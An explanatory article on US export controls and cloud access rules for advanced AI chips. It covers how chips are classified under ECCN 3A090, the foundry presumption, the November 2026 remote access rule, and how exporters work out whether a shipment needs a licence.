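# Export controls and cloud access rules for advanced AI chips

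## The AI supply chain and the two aims of regulating it

Governments regulate AI hardware mainly through export controls, which restrict where advanced chips may go and who may use them, and competition law, which restrains the few companies that make the chips or rent them out. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The computing power these chips supply, whether owned or rented, is called compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the rules.

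The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. AI models rely on much the same kind of calculation. Nvidia's GPUs lead the market. Google designs a more specialised chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which leaves out functions that AI does not need.

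Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a job is given in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips run faster when the numbers are less precise. As a rough rule, halving the bits in each number doubles the speed, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the bit length.

In training, a model learns by adjusting billions of internal values using a huge body of text, images or other data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate from Our World in Data. The same source estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models, including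 many of the newest, have no figure for training compute, so a larger run may well exist.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a real training run gets 30% of the peak. At that rate, a run of GPT-6 Astra's size would occupy 100,000 H100s for a year. Newer chips are faster, so OpenAI presumably needed fewer of them or less time. Inference takes far fewer chips per copy of a model, perhaps a few dozen, but popular models run in very many copies. Amazon's cloud business estimated some years ago that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

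### From design software to an hourly rental

The H100 is also a good chip to follow through the supply chain because analysts still use it as the unit for measuring stocks of other chips.

Nvidia's engineers design an AI chip by writing an abstract description of the circuit, which electronic design automation programs turn into a physical blueprint. MacroPolo, a think tank, names Cadence and Synopsys as the leading suppliers of these programs. The design work takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy research institute IAPS. Engineers design the chip for one particular manufacturing process, using specifications that the factory provides, so a designer who wants to change factories has to redo a lot of work. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, and Marvell and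 Alchip as supporting Amazon's in-house chip unit, Annapurna Labs.

Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. It sends the design files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC coats a 300-millimetre silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etches away what the pattern exposes, and repeats this layer by layer through hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Huawei's chips are made through a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted the company's access to TSMC.

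The bare chip is of little use without memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. TSMC then mounts the processor and the stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring, a technique called CoWoS. ASE, Amkor and JCET are the major companies in chip packaging and testing more generally. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so manufacturers cannot quickly meet a surge in demand.

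Packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all the HBM made in the second half of that year.

The packaged chip next goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell finished servers under their own names. Nvidia's own eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts. Data centres hold racks of these servers, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s at Amazon would need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Some AI developers build their own data centres.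 The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Most developers rent instead, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Sastry and colleagues used a 2023 estimate of about $5.60 an hour for one H100, for a customer who committed to three years. The customer sends instructions over a network and gets results back, and the chip stays where it is. A company can thus use chips that it could not lawfully import. BIS set out to narrow this gap with its remote access rule of November 2026.

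### Why regulators reach for the hardware

A government that wants a say in who builds powerful AI could try to control compute, data, algorithms or people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few firms produce it.

Large clusters are hard to hide. They need building permits, cooling and enough power for tens of thousands of American homes, and most are probably visible in satellite images. But those images show very little about what the computers are being used for. The same building may host ordinary business software, so a regulator who wants to know what each customer is training has to get that information from the operator, which raises privacy problems.

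Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It also helps that two users cannot have the same processing time at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Chips are also easy to count, and their specifications are measurable, so lawmakers can set numerical thresholds. These numbers capture some uses better than others. Inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A rule based only on operations per second would have missed much of the growth in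 agent capacity.

The last property, concentration, may matter most in practice. A rule that ASML, TSMC and a handful of chip designers obey covers nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China. It also affects few other chips and can exempt phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

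The same authors rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on each of the four properties. Compute rated high on all four, and no other input rated high on any. These ratings are judgements, and the facts behind them can change. Concentration is the most likely to change, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

The main limit on regulating AI through chips is that researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year. Hardware is also getting cheaper. An H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 flagship. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history.

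Sastry and colleagues reply, reasonably, that better algorithms help everyone, including the companies with the most chips, so the best models should still come from the few developers who can afford the largest clusters. A control that aims to keep a rival some distance behind the leaders can therefore keep working as algorithms improve, but one that aims to keep a particular dangerous ability out of someone's hands will work only for a time. Some abilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, at least a hundred times less than a general model such as GPT-4.

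Evidence from December 2026 suggests that the expiry dates may be close. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, states that most of Anthropic's frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less". On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ FLOP is about three months' work for 40,000 H100s. It is also the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their training runs, and no developer had then done a run that large. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) concluded from the paper's statement that schemes for watching large clusters might soon miss dangerous models. Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, and that the strongest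 may well have used more. That seems right, and since GPT-6 Astra used nine times the old threshold, large clusters plainly still give an advantage. But a regulator still using a threshold set in 2023 would now be missing models that pushed the frontier.

### Denying compute and keeping it open

Export controls aim to deny advanced compute to particular countries, companies and uses. The American controls are aimed above all at Chinese military and frontier AI work. The basic instrument is the export licence, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, which the licensing agency may refuse or grant with conditions. When BIS (2026) released the remote access rule, it wrote that existing restrictions must not be circumvented "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". In the same press release, BIS commits the United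 States to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. Most of the difficulty in the rules comes from trying to deny access selectively.

The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the press release are AI chips, not a new and more powerful class of hardware. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything except statutory documents. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the scope of the term is the same. She also found departments using both terms on one page. A search of US documents from after September 2026 therefore needs to cover both. Researchers mostly reserve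 "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's.

The other aim is to keep compute open to everyone the controls do not exclude. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. A supplier that can raise prices, favour its own products or make it expensive to leave therefore has a lot of influence over who can develop AI. A shortage increases that influence. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which no start-up could afford to do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own AI products while renting compute to other AI developers.

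Competition authorities have two main tools. In a market investigation, an authority studies how a whole market works, whether or not any firm has broken the law, and in some countries it can then order changes. In a merger review, it examines a merger or takeover and can block the deal or impose conditions if competition would suffer.

The two aims conflict over how many cloud companies there should be. An export agency can supervise three large companies more easily than three hundred small ones, but a competition authority would usually prefer the three hundred. Heavy paperwork can further favour large companies, since they can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warn that powerful corporations may try to use such controls for their own ends.

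## Working out whether a chip is controlled

Exporters have to classify a chip before they can tell whether a shipment needs a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled products within the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. Paragraphs a and b of that entry set performance thresholds for processors, with paragraph a covering the more powerful ones. The thresholds apply whether the maker calls the processor a GPU, a TPU, a neural processor or a custom chip. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory.

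### Calculating performance and density

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The full entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

AI chips spend most of their time on multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third. MacTOPS is the peak number of these operations per second, in trillions. Data sheets usually count each one as two operations, so the advertised speed already includes the 2 in the formula. The classifier then only has to multiply the advertised speed by the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Doubling the advertised speed first would make the TPP twice as high as it should be.

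Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and the highest TPP among them counts. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, even if no real program reaches it.

Many data sheets also give a "sparse" speed, usually twice the ordinary, or "dense", speed. The sparse speed assumes that half the numbers in one of the tables being multiplied are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS counts only the dense speed. Since manufacturers like to advertise the larger number, this is probably the easiest step to get wrong.

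The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A die is a piece of silicon cut from the disc, and one packaged chip can hold several. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Most processes from 16 nanometres down use them. A maker therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors.

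Without a density test, a buyer could avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of about 3,958 but the same density, so paragraph a would still cover it. The density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a tenth of an H100, with a TPP of 1,583, would fall outside the entry altogether. But the buyer would have to package and connect ten times as many chips.

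The thresholds combine as follows.

| TPP | Outside both paragraphs | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

The next step is to check whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. If it is neither, and its TPP is under 4,800, paragraphs a and b do not apply, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or more, the chip stays in the entry whatever its market. Below that threshold, manufacturers partly determine the classification themselves, because the same silicon can be controlled as a server product and uncontrolled as a gaming card. The chip's classification also affects that of the servers and circuit boards that contain it, because BIS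 classifies those partly by the processor inside.

### Four chips

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so the dense speed is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed gives almost the same TPP. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.4. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the chip falls under 3A090.a.

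Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and the chip falls just below the thresholds. Its dense 8-bit speed is 296 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 2,368. The die is the same size as the H100's, so the density is about 2.9. At that TPP, paragraph b only covers chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 falls outside it. If the TPP were 32 points higher, paragraph b would cover the chip, because the minimum density drops to 1.6 at a TPP of 2,400. Someone classifying the chip who mistakenly used its sparse speed would get a TPP of 4,736 and put it in paragraph b.

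The density rule also explains why the H20 has such a large die for such a slow chip. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres to stay out of paragraph b, far more than any factory can print as a single die. The H20 is therefore close to the fastest chip that Nvidia could have made from one die without triggering the entry. BIS later wrote to Nvidia directly to require a licence for it anyway.

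The B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, shows why the classifier has to check every bit length. Its dense speed is about 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 40,000. At 4 bits it reaches about 15,000 trillion, so the TPP that counts is 60,000. The package holds two dies with a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 37. The chip is clearly controlled under 3A090.a at either bit length, but the choice matters much more where a rule adds up TPP across many chips, as the November 2026 remote access rule does with its 12,000,000 TPP threshold for data centres.

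Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 has a dense 8-bit speed of about 661 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,285. That keeps it in 3A090.a, even though Nvidia sells it for gaming rather than for data centres. An exporter may still be able to ship it without an individual licence under one of two exceptions, NAC and ACA. NAC requires the exporter to notify BIS first. ACA covers shipments that need no notice, including some transfers within China under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

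Nvidia then made the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer processing units and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is still about 7.7, so a data-centre chip with the same specifications would come under paragraph a. The 4090 D is exempt because it is a gaming card with a TPP under 4,800.

### Why the first chip test failed

Under the first test, which BIS wrote in October 2022, the entry covered a chip only if it had processing performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made sense because a large training run divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly have to share their results, so a chip with slow links is less useful for training.

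Nvidia's leading chip in China at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia brought out the A800, the same processor with the links cut to 400. It then made the H800, an H100 with links that ran at 400 instead of 900. Both chips kept their full peak speed at the bit lengths that AI developers use, and Nvidia could sell both in China without a licence.

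Slower links turned out to be a fairly mild handicap, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS later wrote that some uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph with paragraphs a and b, which have no condition about links. The A800 and H800 both have a TPP over 4,800, so they immediately fell under paragraph a. A manufacturer also has to give up far more performance to escape the new test. The H800 had all of the H100's TPP, while the H20 has 15% of it.

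The old test was weak mainly because a chip had to exceed limits on both processing speed and link speed before the control applied. A designer could avoid the control by staying under whichever limit was easier. If BIS had made the two speeds separate grounds for control, the A800 would have been covered from the start.

### What peak speed leaves out

The test no longer counts the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100. Paragraphs a and b also leave out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 passed the test even though it reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100.

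This matters most for inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's internal values from memory. If these values take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and an H100 at most 48 times. The H20 can therefore write a single answer faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

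The H20 has an advantage only in some tasks. When a model reads a long document, the chip processes many tokens at once, and calculation is the bottleneck. The same is true when a chip serves many users together, because it reads the values once and uses them for everyone. For training, the H100 is far ahead. But AI agents write a lot of text, so the gap in the test matters more as their use grows.

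BIS seems to have noticed that the list entry leaves out memory bandwidth. The licensing policy for China that BIS (2026) adopted in January sets limits on both TPP (under 21,000) and total memory bandwidth (under 6,500 gigabytes a second). The policy covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The list entry does not distinguish between the two chips. Memory bandwidth can thus affect whether an application qualifies for the more lenient review, but not whether the chip is in 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

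Adding a memory threshold to the list would be simple in principle, and would catch the next chip like the H20 without a special letter to the manufacturer. But BIS would have another number to keep up to date, and a badly chosen one could cover processors that have little to do with frontier AI. As 2022 showed, the threshold should be an alternative to the TPP test. If a chip had to meet both to be controlled, designers could avoid the controls by staying under either one.

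### High-bandwidth memory

BIS controls the memory when it is sold separately. Paragraph c covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or by the area of the package if the stack is inside one. A stack of the kind used on Nvidia's H100 delivers about 670 gigabytes per second from a footprint of roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is around 6, three times the limit.

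Memory that meets the density threshold counts as HBM whether or not it follows the specifications of JEDEC, the body that standardises memory chips, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by slightly changing the design and renaming it.

Paragraph c does not apply to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The classifier then looks only at the processor. HBM that needs a licence when exported alone can therefore be exported as part of a chip that paragraphs a and b do not cover. BIS kept paragraph c in force where the attached logic chip serves only as the memory's control interface. Otherwise, a supplier could have avoided the paragraph by attaching a simple chip to each stack and calling it a processor.

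### The foundry presumption

Whoever classifies a chip needs to know how fast it is. The designer knows, but the foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, often does not. It has only the designer's layout file to go by. According to BIS, the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse that file, and the chip's performance is hard to work out from it anyway. A customer who wants a controlled chip also has an incentive to understate its speed.

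From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. This didn't cover chips with fewer transistors, some of which BIS found could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order dies just below the line and pay another company to package them into something more powerful. BIS reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

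In January 2025 BIS put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. When a foundry or an outside packaging company exports an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", it must presume that the chip comes under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The term covers any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, which includes a vast number of ordinary chips. (The nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing processes, and smaller numbers are newer.) Unless the manufacturer can overcome the presumption, it must follow the licence rules for a leading AI chip, even for a television processor.

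BIS based the presumption on process generation because a foundry immediately knows which generation it is using, and nobody can lie to the foundry about it. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so a shop that exports finished laptops classifies them in the normal way. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* identifies two purposes for the presumption: getting the classification right and giving the government direct oversight of designers and packagers.

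The 2025 rule gave manufacturers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** The foundry can rely on a data sheet or statement of the TPP and performance density if it comes from an approved or authorised designer. BIS began with 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also have to give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter.
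- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can declare that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of the 24 packaging companies on a BIS list can make the same declaration.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must have applied for approved status to keep its authorised status, which expires 180 days after it applies.

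To check the transistor limit, the manufacturer multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all the dies in the package. A single die reaches the limit of 30 billion at 300 square millimetres if the process fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, and at 150 if it fits 200 million. This method tends to overstate the count because few designs fill every square millimetre, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. For close cases, the manufacturer can count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software.

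For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS left out 2028 in the text it published in February 2025, so on a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year. A worse error in the same text is that manufacturers are to presume that chips *below* the transistor limits are controlled, whereas in the explanation published a month earlier the presumption applies to chips *exceeding* them. BIS must have meant chips exceeding the limits, since the packaging routes would make no sense otherwise.

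### What changed in November 2026

The designer's nationality did not matter under either packaging route. A Chinese company could have an advanced chip made in Taiwan if TSMC or an approved packager confirmed that its transistor count was low enough. The company could not use the first route, because BIS does not accept designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

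BIS's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), reduced the options for designers in countries for which AI chips need a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers who are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

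The Korean journalist 이 (2026) gives the most specific account in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. He reports that both packaging routes are now closed to designers with a location or ultimate parent in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. He says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting their designs to stay under the transistor limit, and having the chips made in Korea or Taiwan.

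If that account is right, the effect depends largely on who designs the chip. Nvidia and MediaTek are unaffected because they are approved. A small Malaysian designer loses the routes it probably relied on, but can still apply for approval. A Chinese designer has no route left, and its foundry needs a licence for every advanced logic chip, whatever the chip does.

Within a day, TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people quoted in The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers may generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without HBM or advanced packaging. That restriction looks stricter than the presumption itself, which does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules.

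Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or smaller, so the halt also covers several generations of chips that are poorly suited to frontier AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among the products at risk, many of which would fall far below a TPP of 1,600. BIS has accepted this broad coverage because a dishonest customer can hardly cheat a test based on the process, which the foundry always knows. Chinese designers of harmless chips now depend on how quickly BIS handles their foundries' licence applications. When BIS introduced the presumption in 2025, it expected only about 375 extra applications a year, but the packaging routes were still open to these designers then.

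## Working out whether a shipment needs a licence

An exporter who has classified a chip still has to find out whether US law applies to it, where it is going, who ultimately owns the buyer, whether BIS has blacklisted anyone in the deal, and what the buyer will do with the chip. A favourable answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, an H100 can go to Germany without a licence, but not if the German buyer belongs to a Chinese company.

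### Foreign-made chips

The EAR cover everything in the United States or shipped from it, as well as American-made goods anywhere in the world. Many AI chips fall outside these categories because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they often go straight to server factories elsewhere in Asia. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending the EAR to items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The version for advanced computing covers chips and computers that meet the specifications on the control list. TSMC and Samsung rely on American machines, so an AI chip from either normally comes under US rules, even if the designer has no business in the United States.

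This version once applied only to certain destinations and buyers, but the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended it worldwide. BIS kept that extension when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster points out. A foreign product can also come under the EAR if controlled American parts make up enough of its value. The new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies has no minimum share.

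A chip that is subject to the EAR doesn't necessarily need a licence, but the exporter still has to work through the remaining questions. Foreign companies sometimes learn late that they have to do this. Bosch, the German engineering company, sold Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. The goods were subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, and Huawei was on a US blacklist. Bosch reported the violations itself and in June 2026 agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the sales, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

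A chip can also need a licence after its first sale, for either a re-export or an in-country transfer. A re-export sends the chip from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a country. A Malaysian company that resells a server therefore has to ask much the same questions as the American company that supplied it.

### Where the chip is going

BIS sorts countries into groups according to its concerns about them. Country Group D:1 covers national security and includes China, Russia and Vietnam. D:4 covers missile technology and includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar. D:5 is the arms embargo group. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send a 3A090.a chip, or a server containing one, to any country in these three groups, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

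Some countries are in more than one group. Israel, for instance, is in both D:4 and A:6. Before the November rule, BIS did not enforce the requirement for D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, the two groups of mostly friendly countries. Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as restoring the older requirements, so this exclusion presumably still applies.

Less powerful items need a licence for a different set of destinations. The eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), the government's online text of the relevant regulation as of June, requires a licence for 3A090.b chips going to the three D groups, with the same exclusion. Separately sold HBM needs one only for D:5 countries and Macau. BIS put the requirement for the five added countries in the paragraph that had dealt with 3A090.a chips, so that requirement probably doesn't apply to 3A090.b chips.

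BIS said it added the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that lawfully sold chips might go to a buyer, or be put to a use, that required a licence nobody had obtained. From May 2025 until the new rule, companies from these countries could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence.

Politics probably affected the timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling to China. The department released the rule as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which a Council on Foreign Relations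 fellow had never known to happen with a BIS rule.

The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to move them to a more restrictive country group. An exporter signing a two-year supply contract in the Philippines, for example, would therefore be wise to include a clause on what happens if a licence becomes necessary.

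In the five countries, a recipient is exempt from the new requirement if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exemption depends on regular reports. Stan writes that the exempt companies file them monthly, but Morrison Foerster puts the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. Morrison Foerster is more likely to be right, since its lawyers were advising clients on the regulation. A chip seller who relies on the exemption should therefore not assume that the customer will do the reporting.

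The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, but it covers only the five added countries. Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence, or some other authorisation, for a data centre in Saudi Arabia. The exemption also leaves the other controls in place, so an American-owned data centre in Singapore cannot use it to supply large amounts of compute to a Chinese company.

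### Where the buyer has its headquarters

BIS also applies a headquarters test, because a Chinese company could otherwise easily avoid the destination test by setting up a subsidiary in a country where chips can be sent without a licence. Under the headquarters test, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, however many holding companies are in between.

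The headquarters test dates from November 2023, but for a year exporters had reason to doubt whether it still applied. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for 3A090.a chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and some exporters then asked whether the test had also stopped applying. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain high-end chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

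BIS said on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test had never stopped applying, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not tell data centres to switch off chips they already had. Its position on the test makes sense historically, but an exporter would have had trouble working it out from the regulations, because the published text still required a licence for every country while BIS enforced that requirement for only some countries and companies. The November rule removed the worldwide requirement, which brought the text much closer to what BIS enforces.

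A company headquartered in Singapore with many small Chinese shareholders may have no Chinese parent, and would then pass the headquarters test. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. Even without a Chinese parent, Chinese ownership should prompt the exporter to ask who will actually use the chips.

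### Blacklisted parties and end uses

The exporter next checks every party to the deal against the Entity List, BIS's list of companies and other organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Goods that could otherwise be shipped to a country without a licence may need one if a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. BIS usually presumes that it will refuse applications for these licences.

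Routing the goods through an unlisted subsidiary or another country doesn't remove the need for a licence. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a listed company in China. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the machines and the most the law allowed.

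Checking names may not be enough, because a shipment to an unlisted subsidiary may need a licence under BIS's ownership rule. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, and made a large minority stake a warning sign that requires further checks. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended these changes until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS extended the suspension, the ownership rule is back in force. An exporter has to confirm this before relying on a name search.

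The last check is what the buyer will do with the chips. BIS requires licences for certain military, weapons and intelligence uses even where the destination and buyer would not otherwise require one. Since November 2026 it has also required one for any destination if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) quotes the regulatory definition of knowledge, which includes "an awareness of a high probability". Avoiding an obvious question therefore gives an exporter little protection.

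### One server, four buyers

Suppose a dealer wants to sell a server containing eight H100s, which are 3A090.a chips. No party is on the Entity List or owned by a company that is, and no buyer plans a prohibited use.

The dealer can ship to an American company's subsidiary in Singapore without an individual licence, but somebody has to file the reports. Although Singapore is one of the five added countries, the exemption covers the sale because the parent is headquartered in the United States.

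The dealer needs a licence to ship to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia, even if the data centre has a clean record and only local customers. If the same company built its data centre in Japan, the dealer would not need a licence, because Japan is outside the D groups and the company has no parent in a D:5 country.

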